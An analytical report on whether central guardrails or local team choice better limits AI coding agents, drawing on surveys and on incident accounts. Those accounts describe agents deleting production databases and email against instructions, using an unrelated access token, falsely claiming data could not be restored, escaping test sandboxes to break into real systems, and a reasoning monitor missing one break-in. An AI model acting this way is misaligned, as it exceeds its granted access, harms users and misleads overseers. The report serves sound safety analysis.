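Microsoft has used both a compulsory rule and a default to increase the use of multifactor authentication (MFA). The compulsory rule covers every personal account older than 60 days, while MFA use among organizations had reached only 37% four years after security defaults began. The two groups differ in many ways, but a default never covers customers who turn it off, and it usually doesn't cover those who made their own choice before it was introduced.

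In return, a default makes it easier to deal with unusual needs. In the first months of security defaults, a few hundred organizations opted out, mostly to use Microsoft's more detailed sign-in policies. Microsoft didn't have to know in advance who they were. With a compulsory rule, somebody has to find every legitimate use before the deadline or break it, which is why Snowflake's timetable slipped and Google had to add exceptions. Even a small change can affect many people. Penn State's *Changes coming to strengthen multifactor authentication protections* (2026) tells staff and students that Microsoft will end MFA by text message and phone call from February 2027, so everyone who relies on either will have to register another method.

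A trial period can reduce this problem. When Microsoft introduced a new set of sign-in policies in 2023, it recorded whom they would affect for 90 days without enforcing them, and customers could adjust or disable them before they took effect. These policies are separate from Microsoft's rule requiring MFA for Azure, its cloud platform. Before enforcing a new block on agents, a security office could spend a few weeks logging which commands the block would have stopped.

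An organization can also turn a vendor's default into its own central limit. Removing Amazon's public-access lock requires a permission that a company can use a service control policy to deny to every team except the one that runs its public website. The company can then enforce the lock without waiting for Amazon to make it compulsory, and Amazon doesn't need to know which companies have public websites.

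If the company of 200 teams introduced a safer default for its agents and 94% of teams kept it, the same share as among Microsoft's existing customers, 12 teams would turn it off. That would be a good result if the setting affected only each team's own test data, because those 12 probably include the teams with a real reason to change it. If the setting protected the customer database that all 200 teams share, the safety of that database would still depend on the 12 teams that opted out.

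## Surveys on the costs of strict control and of none

Platforms can count how many accounts keep a default setting, but those counts don't measure how much work a limit delayed or how many people got around it. Surveys of organizations and their staff cover both, as well as whether the organizations have any rules for AI at all.

### How many organizations have rules for AI

IBM (2026) published the latest edition of its annual data breach study in July. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, did the fieldwork at 602 organizations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) analyzes the study in detail and compares its figures on AI rules with those of the 2025 edition.

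| Share of breached organizations | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| AI policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
| No AI policy | 41% | 35% |
| Strict approval process for new AI systems | 45% | 38% |
| Software for governing AI | 39% | 33% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |

The study's headline figure is the 68% of organizations with no AI policy in place, but nearly half of those were writing one. The share that neither had a policy nor was writing one fell. The share with a policy fell too, from 37% to 32%. Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so that drop may only mean that it interviewed different companies. It chose participants by judgment and, by its own account, favored those with more mature security programs. The percentages therefore describe these 602 organizations and don't estimate rates among companies in general.

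In 2026, 40% of the organizations controlled access to their AI models and data, more than had a finished policy, and 46% secured the credentials that machines and agents use in AI workflows. Only 29% audited for unapproved AI, so many probably don't know which agents they are running, and managed settings can't restrict agents they haven't found.

Only 19% reported that their governance and security teams worked together on AI, though respondents could choose several answers and some may have left this one out. Still, a company where the two teams don't work together can easily have a rule against deleting production data that nobody has enforced through database permissions.

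Open-source projects publish their rules, so researchers can read them instead of asking. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub (about 12%) and added those of 36 well-known projects and organizations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Two-thirds require a person to be closely involved, for example by reviewing and testing the code, and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable for it.

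These projects let contributors choose their tools but keep control over what enters the code. Their most common response to bad contributions is to close them quickly. This works because a contribution has no effect until a maintainer accepts it. A company whose agents can reach a live database has no such checkpoint, since an agent may do damage while it is still working.

### Counting shadow AI

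Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use for work without the organization's approval. According to ComplexDiscovery, 43% of the sample in IBM's 2026 study had security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier.

The increase may be smaller than it looks. ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more* describes the 2025 figure as the share of organizations that had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, while Cybersecurity Dive describes the 2026 figure as a share of security incidents. If the two figures measure different things, they can't show a doubling. Neither figure measures how many employees use unapproved tools. A company with one careless employee counts the same as a company with a thousand if each has had an incident.

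A company can look for shadow AI in its network traffic, browser records, sign-in logs and expense claims. All of these can miss an employee who photographs a screen with a personal phone. An anonymous staff survey could catch that, but some people won't admit to breaking a rule, and others don't know which tools the company has approved. Companies that search harder will also find more, so a rising count may partly reflect better detection.

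The definition also makes it hard to tell whether bans backfire. Suppose 1,000 people in the imaginary company use an outside chatbot with permission. The company bans it, and 700 of them stop. Shadow AI rises from zero to 300 people, although use of the chatbot has fallen by 70%. If the company then provides its own chatbot and 200 of the 300 switch, shadow AI falls to 100. Approving the outside chatbot again would cut shadow AI to zero, even though everyone could go on pasting in the same customer data. To judge a ban or an approved substitute, the company would need to measure total use and the data that leaves its systems.

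Samsung's ban on generative AI tools is the best-known case. In the spring of 2023 its engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT, and in May the company barred staff from using such tools on company devices and networks. It called the ban temporary while it prepared a safer way to use them. In November it presented Gauss, its own model, which staff could use. Samsung evidently didn't see a ban as a permanent solution, but these events don't show how many people ignored it or whether those people switched to Gauss.

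DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) concludes that when rules on AI are unclear, some developers use it less than they could, for fear of overstepping, while others use it in ways their company wouldn't allow. DORA is a research group at Google Cloud that studies how organizations build and release software. It surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 and also held 78 in-depth interviews, in which developers regularly said they didn't know their employer's position on AI. One interviewee had held back because nobody at work talked about AI and using it secretly was unappealing.

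In the survey, AI use was associated with less friction at work in organizations with a "clear and communicated AI stance." DORA says this measures clarity and awareness, not the policy's content. However, two of the measure's four questions ask whether the employer expects people to use AI and whether it supports experiments, and a company with a clear ban would score badly on both. The result therefore supports clear permission over vagueness, but it doesn't show that a clear ban works equally well.

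Slow approval can also push people toward less protection. Anthropic reports that engineers at Gusto, tired of permission prompts, were moving toward bypassing the checks entirely, and that Gusto adopted the automatic reviewer to stop this. This is one customer's account in a vendor's announcement, but it is consistent with measurements showing that many Claude Code users had turned prompts off.

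### AI access controls at breached organizations

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) found that 92% of the organizations with an AI-related breach, which it describes as an attack on AI models or applications, lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. This is the study's most quoted AI finding, but it means little without knowing how many of the other organizations also lacked those controls. Of all 602 organizations, 40% had them and 60% didn't.

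Based on the published percentages, about 126 of the 602 organizations (21%) had an AI-related incident. If 92% of those lacked access controls, then about 116 lacked them and 10 had them. Across the whole sample, about 361 organizations lacked controls and 241 had them. So roughly 32% of organizations without controls had an AI-related incident, compared with 4% of those with controls.

Part of that large gap is probably real, because limiting who can reach a system makes it harder to attack. But an organization that has just suffered an AI breach is likely to conclude that its controls weren't "proper", even if it would have called them adequate a month earlier. The question about all 602 covered access controls on AI models and data, which may be an easier standard to meet. Organizations with access controls probably also have better security in other respects.

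The sample also leaves out every organization that avoided a breach, including any whose good controls prevented one. The gap among companies in general could therefore be wider or narrower than 32% to 4%.

In the same study, breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. If they made up 43% of the total, the remaining breaches averaged about $4.69 million, a difference of $0.7 million. Ponemon estimates these costs from interviews, not financial records. Large companies have more employees who might use unapproved tools and more data to lose, so company size could explain some of the difference. IBM also sells the kind of security products its findings support.

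The reported causes of AI-related incidents are more useful to a security office than the costs. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud configuration mistakes (27%). A company can check these settings for all 200 teams without knowing much about each team's work.

### Approval by an outside board

Many companies require a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, to approve significant changes to live software. The board makes each decision centrally, whereas a block centralizes only the rule. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose employers required approval from such a board or from a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA measures performance by how fast teams release software and how well the releases go. The survey found no evidence that formal approval was associated with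 a lower share of failed changes.

Earlier work by the same research program had similar findings. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reports that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the rate of failed changes.

A ratio of 2.6 is large, but most organizations with boards could still be better than low performers. If 10% of respondents without a board were low performers, about 26% of those with one would be. The survey also asked about organizations at a single point in time, so poor performance may have led to the boards. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. A company that creates a board after a series of outages will have both a board and a poor record, even if the board helps.

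DORA thinks approval boards make things worse by encouraging teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, and its survey data supported this. But large batches also distort DORA's change fail rate, which it now defines as the share of deployments that need immediate repair. Suppose that each of 20 changes independently has a 2% chance of causing a failure. If the team releases them one at a time, each deployment has a 2% chance of failing. If it releases them together, the chance is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

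Now suppose that a board catches half of the bad changes, which reduces each change's risk to 1%. A combined release of twenty changes still fails about 18% of the time. By this measure the team with the board looks nine times worse, although it sends its customers half as many bad changes. Large releases do make it harder to find the faulty change, but a survey could find no improvement in the failure rate even if the board stopped some bad changes.

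Boards seem to reject very few changes. Team Topologies quotes a review of financial firms in which boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none during 2019. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody was paying attention. Teams may prepare more carefully because they know a board will review their changes.

The evidence against sending every change to a board is stronger. Forrester's *The New Change Management* draws on a separate survey, which found no correlation between this practice and availability, business results or failure rates. Effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but this may be partly circular, because people whose systems stay up are more likely to call their process effective.

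DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change and that automated tests catch mistakes early. It also recommends building security controls into the platform and development tools, so that nobody has to check them by hand. One example in the 2019 report amounts to a central limit, because software stops any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. DORA's findings therefore count against having people outside the team judge individual changes, but they are compatible with rules that software enforces on everyone.

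Respondents who understood how to get a change approved were also 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. The company of 200 teams might recover some of the time it loses to the limit by publishing how teams can get an exception.

### Internal platforms

An internal developer platform is a set of shared tools and services for building, testing and releasing software, usually run by a central team. Companies build these platforms mainly for convenience, but a platform becomes a central control when teams must use it and can do only what it permits.

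In a DORA (2024) survey of about 3,000 people, teams were 6% more productive where the organization had a dedicated platform team. But platform users had 8% lower throughput, meaning fewer changes reached live systems in a given period. TechTarget reports that change stability was also 14% lower, so updates led to more repair work. DORA notes that such drawbacks may arise particularly when a company requires use of the platform throughout an application's life.

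This result matters because advocates of shared platforms expect them to make releases both faster and safer. Its weakness is the small comparison group, since 89% of respondents used a platform and only about 330 could say how work went without one. Google Cloud also notes that platforms are more common in larger firms, which may release software more slowly for other reasons. The company suggests that performance may dip while a platform is new and then recover. That is plausible, but testing it would require following the same organizations for several years.

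The same survey found that users were 5% more productive when they could complete tasks on the platform without involving another team. This arrangement is close to Oates's case for local choice, because a central group supplies the tools and each team decides when to use them.

The 2025 survey asked about AI and platforms together. AI use was associated with higher throughput, reversing the previous year's result, but still with more instability. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget that the change was "not a huge improvement". In 2025 DORA measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary, so these results can't be compared with the 8% and 14% from 2024.

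Where platforms were good, AI use was associated with better results for the organization but also with more friction for its developers. DORA suggests that a good platform may block inappropriate uses of AI, in which case the extra friction isn't necessarily bad for the organization. That could be right, but a platform that blocked harmless work would produce the same complaints, and the survey didn't ask what developers were trying to do when they ran into friction.

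DORA's wording can make its findings sound firmer than they are. In its 2025 report, DORA often writes of AI's "impact", but it explains in a note that the results are comparisons between people and that it doesn't want to give false assurance about causes. DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) builds on the survey with a framework for estimating the financial return on AI tools. It sensibly keeps throughput and instability as separate measures, because a company that counted only released changes would reward its teams for loosening limits.

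### Productivity with fewer interruptions

Anthropic found that customers who used the automatic reviewer submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). This is the main figure for how much permission prompts reduce developers' output, but Anthropic doesn't describe the comparison group.

Differences between users could account for most of that figure. Suppose half of a company's developers use Claude heavily and submit 12 pull requests a month, the other half submit 8, and the reviewer has no effect on anyone's output. If 75% of the heavy users and 25% of the others turn the reviewer on, developers with it will average 11 pull requests a month and those without it 9, a difference of 22%.

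The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of what they achieve. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that, in data from more than 10,000 developers, AI assistants were associated with 98% more merged pull requests but no improvement in how fast or how well organizations delivered software. Faros sells tools that measure such things. Its result concerns AI assistants in general, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it shows that 25% more pull requests might yield a much smaller gain for the company.

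People's own estimates of the time they save are no steadier. The software company Atlassian surveys developers every year, and the share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in its 2026 survey, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). AI tools improved greatly over that year, so they probably didn't become that much less useful. The survey may have drawn different respondents, or developers may have forgotten how long the work used to take. A company that based its limits on such answers could reach opposite conclusions a year apart.

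Garner Health avoided self-selection by using managed settings to make the automatic reviewer the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic says the company no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. Because everyone switched at once, comparing the months before and after would be fairer than comparing volunteers with everyone else, but Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

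Other customers moved human review to after the agents finish their work. At Adobe, a team that maintains pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries lets agents build and check the pages, and engineers review the finished pull requests. Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review their work in the morning. Agents no longer have to wait for answers to permission prompts, and a person still decides whether the code goes live. Later review gives less protection against damage an agent does during the night.

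### Harm that respondents never see

Suppose the imaginary company blocks its agents from deleting cloud resources and surveys its 3,000 developers three months later. 400 developers say the block has delayed their work, and 60 admit to running the deletion from a personal script instead. The company can look through the 400 complaints for missing exceptions. The true number of workarounds is probably higher than 60, because some people won't admit to one even anonymously.

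The developers can't tell the company how many disasters the block prevented. A developer whose agent hit the block knows that a command failed, but may not know whether the server was live, whether a backup existed or whether the agent would have stopped by itself. The survey could therefore contain the same 400 complaints and show no benefit whether the block worked perfectly or stopped only harmless deletions.

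To tell these cases apart, the company would have to examine each blocked command and work out what it would have destroyed. It could also introduce the block in half of the teams first and compare the accidents in the two halves. With serious accidents happening only once every few months, that comparison might take years, which is one reason people rely so heavily on reports of individual incidents.

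## Incidents under each arrangement

Incident reports describe particular failures in more detail than any survey, but they can't show how often agents do harm. They are easiest to compare by what access the agent or system had, who granted it, which limit was missing or failed, and what changed afterwards.

### Live data in a test project

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and according to SaaStr, eleven warnings in capital letters failed to stop the agent from changing code.

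The agent could reach live data because Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin didn't know the database was shared, so he never chose to give the agent that access. He could restrain the agent only with written instructions, because Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. heise online reports that he later called the project a demo app, though he had lost about 100 hours of work. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data too. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked about an earlier action generates a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause, and this agent had just been wrong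 about whether the data could be restored.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery and a planning-only mode. Replit now says that its agent can't modify the production database, although it can usually read a copy. This central limit applies only to the agent, and users can still edit live data by hand.

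The agent can still change the live database indirectly. If it removes a column from the test database, publishing the app applies the same change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection at that point is again a permission prompt.

### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, made more of the choices herself. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

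Dataconomy reports a loss of more than 200 emails, while *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes the loss of an entire inbox. Both accounts and the one in Krebs on Security (2026) rely on Yue's own posts, so their agreement adds little evidence. But Yue had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed her.

The same setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox. The real inbox was much busier, and its size caused the agent to lose the instruction. Agent programs commonly shorten the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for new text, which can remove instructions. Yue's trial probably never involved enough email for this to happen.

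Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but she works on AI safety and had tested the agent first, so more user training would be a weak remedy. Losing the instruction would have mattered much less if the agent had not had permission to delete email. Yue could remove that permission for herself, but protecting OpenClaw's other users would require changing the program, for example by adding a check outside the model that holds back every deletion.

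### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's test environment when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the production database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the deletion took nine seconds.

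Nobody had given the agent a way to delete storage for this task, but it found an access token in a file unrelated to its work. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete live data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the token covered the whole account. Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but a deletion sent directly to its API took effect immediately.

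The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, tied to a single project or environment, but Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both could be partly right. A token for one project would have kept the agent out of the others, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe a project token that could change web addresses but not delete storage. If Crane needed to manage the live service's addresses, the narrower token might still have left the live database exposed.

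PocketOS also had written rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, so software enforcing the rule literally would have allowed the deletion. The model didn't apply the rule more broadly either.

The rental companies suffered most, though they had made none of these decisions. Customers arrived on Saturday morning and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Spillovers like this weaken the economic case for local choice.

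Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, and delays deleting the backups too. The delay works without anyone having to recognize an agent or judge its intentions, and a legitimate deletion still goes through two days later.

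### What "user error" explains

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

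Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

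Amazon disputes the cause of the December failure more than what happened. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Those permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it was attempted. Gizmodo makes this point, agreeing that a person could have made the same error but adding that an agent made it. A single case can't show that agents make such errors more often than people, and Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do.

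Even if agents are no more error-prone than people, they can cause more accidents from the same misconfiguration because they do more tasks. Suppose that both wrongly delete something once in 100,000 tasks. Engineers with an overly broad role who do 10,000 tasks a month by hand would cause one accident every ten months on average, while agents using the same role for 100,000 tasks a month would cause one every month. In both cases, it would be true that any tool could have caused the accident.

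"User error" also doesn't specify which user. It could mean the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever assigned the role. If an administrator assigned it, the engineer was working within limits that someone else had set wrongly. Amazon employs both and also makes and sells Kiro, so attributing the incident to user error moves the blame from a product to the staff but keeps it within the company.

After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder reports that Kiro had been working with its operator's permissions and that such review had not been required before. Amazon chose a rule that individual engineers can't waive, whereas retraining might have been enough if the error had been one person's carelessness. The rule still relies on a colleague's judgment, so how much it helps depends on whether that colleague examines the request more closely than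 people usually examine permission prompts.

### One update for every customer

The largest failure of a central arrangement involved security software, not an AI agent. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of threat-detection settings that crashed the computers that received it. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

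Customers had given CrowdStrike's program deep access to their machines because it needs to watch everything else running on them. Many had sensibly chosen to run a slightly older version so that others would discover any faults first. This didn't protect them because the delay applied only to new versions of the program, while CrowdStrike sent settings files to everyone at once. The automated check that should have rejected the faulty file also had a fault.

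CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. A central office can correct a rule that quickly, but the crashed computers often couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The calculation for the company of 200 teams was based on the assumption that a common-mode failure does extra harm because nobody is left to help. Something close to this happened at companies where the whole IT department faced crashed computers at the same time.

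CrowdStrike continued to write such files itself, but then began releasing them in stages and letting customers control when they receive them. AWS's advice to try a new service control policy on a few accounts first has the same purpose.

### Tests with a connection to the internet

In the summer of 2026, AI companies discovered that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve hidden text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

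Three models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Nobody decided to give the models this access, a lapse that resembles the gap in shared responsibility that government agencies warn cloud customers about. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. When that layer was missing, its absence affected every run in those environments. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

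In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

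Both explanations can be true. A closed network would have prevented all of these break-ins, and a more cautious model might have prevented them even with the network open. An investigation that stopped at the misconfiguration would have led to a fix for the network but not for the models' behavior, and Amazon's explanation carries the same risk.

Anthropic also tested its other controls against the three main incidents. The automatic reviewer from Claude Code would have blocked two of them, and the safeguards on a released model would have blocked all three. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This result supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the reviewer in Claude Code.

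Since then, Anthropic has added software that watches for unexpected internet access during tests, blocks the action and alerts a person. The company asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed. It also wants them to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, because a claim can turn out to be false and leave the model with no rule to follow.

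In one test, OpenAI's models got past a hard block by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in their isolated environment, and they reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took actions it wasn't authorized to take.

### A company's own AI tool

On October 30, 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance announced that thieves had withdrawn about $6.3 billion. Its *Security Incident Update* attributed the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop, which gave the attacker access to an internal service. In a fuller account four days later, Binance said the attackers had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

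EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that the internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets. A tool that many staff share can have this effect no matter who set its limits, because an attacker who controls it gains whatever access the company has given it. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* also said Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack.

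Binance rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026). In late November, its co-chief executive, Yi He, said the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would tighten them again (EconoTimes, *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*, 2026). That statement doesn't establish that the loosened permissions made the theft possible. If they did, a central decision to relax central limits was partly responsible, and it would be misleading to call the theft a failure of central control in general.

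The public evidence also doesn't show how much the AI tool mattered. The attackers had prepared for months and had other ways in, so they might have succeeded without it.

### Who could have set the missing limit

In these incidents, the person closest to the work often had no way to set the limit that would have helped. This makes it hard to count Replit, Yue and PocketOS simply as failures of local responsibility, or CrowdStrike, the AI tests and Binance simply as failures of central control.

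| Incident | A limit that would probably have prevented most of the harm | Who could have set it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate test and live databases | Replit |
| Yue's email | Mailbox access without deletion | Yue or the makers of OpenClaw |
| PocketOS | A delay before deletion | Railway |
| Kiro | A narrower role | Amazon's administrators |
| CrowdStrike | Release in stages | CrowdStrike |
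| Anthropic's tests | A sealed network, checked before each run | Anthropic or Irregular |
| Binance | Narrower access for staff and the AI tool | Binance |

Yue is the only individual user in the last column. Lemkin could have kept his live data outside Replit, and Crane could have kept the token off the disk, but only if they had known about dangers that the two platforms hadn't made clear. These cases are therefore some evidence that holding users responsible doesn't work when a platform hides the important choice or doesn't offer it. They are only weak evidence that people choose badly when they have good options.

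The table relies on hindsight, though, and it is easy to name a limit that would have prevented an accident after it has happened. The reports don't show how many useful actions the same limit would have stopped. Railway's 48-hour delay probably interferes with little useful work, but narrower roles at Amazon could slow down engineers who need to repair something urgently.

### Three actions that became no incident

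Anthropic describes three harmful actions that its automatic reviewer stopped inside the company. One was the attempt, mentioned earlier, to use an administrator's role to set up billing access. In another, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

The third incident could have been the most disruptive. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs that run together on a cluster of computers) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

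If the reviewer had missed these commands, the damage could have been worse than Lemkin's 100 lost hours. It caught them, so there was no outage to report, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic, which chose the examples, wanted to promote the reviewer. Nobody can be sure what would have happened without the blocks. Someone might have noticed the published report within a minute, and the excessive billing role might never have caused damage. Counting only disasters hides the reviewer's benefit, but counting every block as a prevented disaster would exaggerate it just as much.

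Hard blocks leave even less of a story, because usually nobody investigates what a refused command would have destroyed.

### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

These incidents became public in different ways. Lemkin, Yue and Crane wrote about theirs on social media, and didn't need an employer's permission because they were describing their own project, inbox or company. A developer in the company of 200 teams would usually need permission, and the company would have good reasons to refuse. The Kiro incident became public because employees spoke anonymously to a newspaper. CrowdStrike couldn't have hidden its failure. Anthropic searched its own records and found its incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

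Public lists therefore probably contain too few local accidents inside large companies. They can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the same deletion, so combining the two lists would count it twice. The OECD's monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, but it can't include a blocked action that nobody has disclosed.

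Comparing published incidents can even make the arrangement with the higher accident rate look safer. Suppose agents under local limits complete 100 million tasks and cause 100 serious accidents, of which the press reports 10. Agents under central limits complete 10 million tasks and cause 20, of which the press reports a larger share, 5, because each affects more people. Readers see twice as many accidents under local limits, but the accident rate is twice as high under central limits, at one in 500,000 tasks compared with one in a million.

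Anthropic's review is unusual because it reports the number of runs examined as well as the number of break-ins. In July the company found that Claude had broken into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were runs of a single exercise against the same target, so they were hardly independent. In August Anthropic also found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

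The figure doesn't apply to ordinary use of agents either, because these models were running without their usual safeguards and were told to attack something. For the company of 200 teams, the equivalent would be the share of its own agents' actions that were destructive attempts, which only the company has the logs to calculate.

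## How far the cloud and phone evidence applies to agents

Most of the long-running evidence on permissions, defaults and central policies comes from cloud accounts and phone apps. Agents share only some features of these systems, so a finding may not apply to agents if they lack the feature that produced it.

### Apps, cloud services and agents

| Feature | Phone app or cloud program | Agent | The difference favors |
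|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The same for every user | Set by each request | Local judgment |
| Choice of actions | Written into the code | Made while running | Central limits |
| Hostile text | Usually just data to display or store | May change what the agent does | Central limits |
| Access | Usually its own identity or role | Often everything its user can reach | Neither, since a company can remove it |

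Google Play can reject a flashlight app that requests the phone's location, because a flashlight has the same purpose for every user. A general-purpose agent may need the customer database for one task, such as answering a complaint, but not for the next. A central office that reviews the agent before deployment therefore learns less than an app reviewer does, and the user's knowledge of the task matters more.

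Because agents can choose their actions, blocking one tool is less effective against an agent than against an app. An ordinary program that lacks a permission usually reports an error and stops, but agents tend to look for another way, as they did in Davidovich and colleagues' experiments and when PocketOS's agent found a token in an unrelated file. Limits on the database or the account work better, but a single team seldom controls those.

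Hostile text also strengthens the case for central limits, because the security office usually knows more about attacks than a team does.

Agents often have broad access because companies reuse permissions designed for apps. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains the problem with OAuth, the common standard for giving a program access to another service without the user's password. The user grants scopes, such as permission to make transfers, which cover a kind of operation but not the payee or the amount. An app's fixed code limits what it does within a scope, but an agent's behavior is much harder to predict. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorized to take. A company can fix much of this by giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions, so this difference between apps and agents isn't a lasting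 argument for either centralized guardrails or per-developer responsibility.

Some of the phone evidence applies to agents almost unchanged. Many Android apps requested more permissions than they used. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared nine of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found that six also requested more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access allowed it to change and delete email, although its tools only read email. OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed these connectors since.

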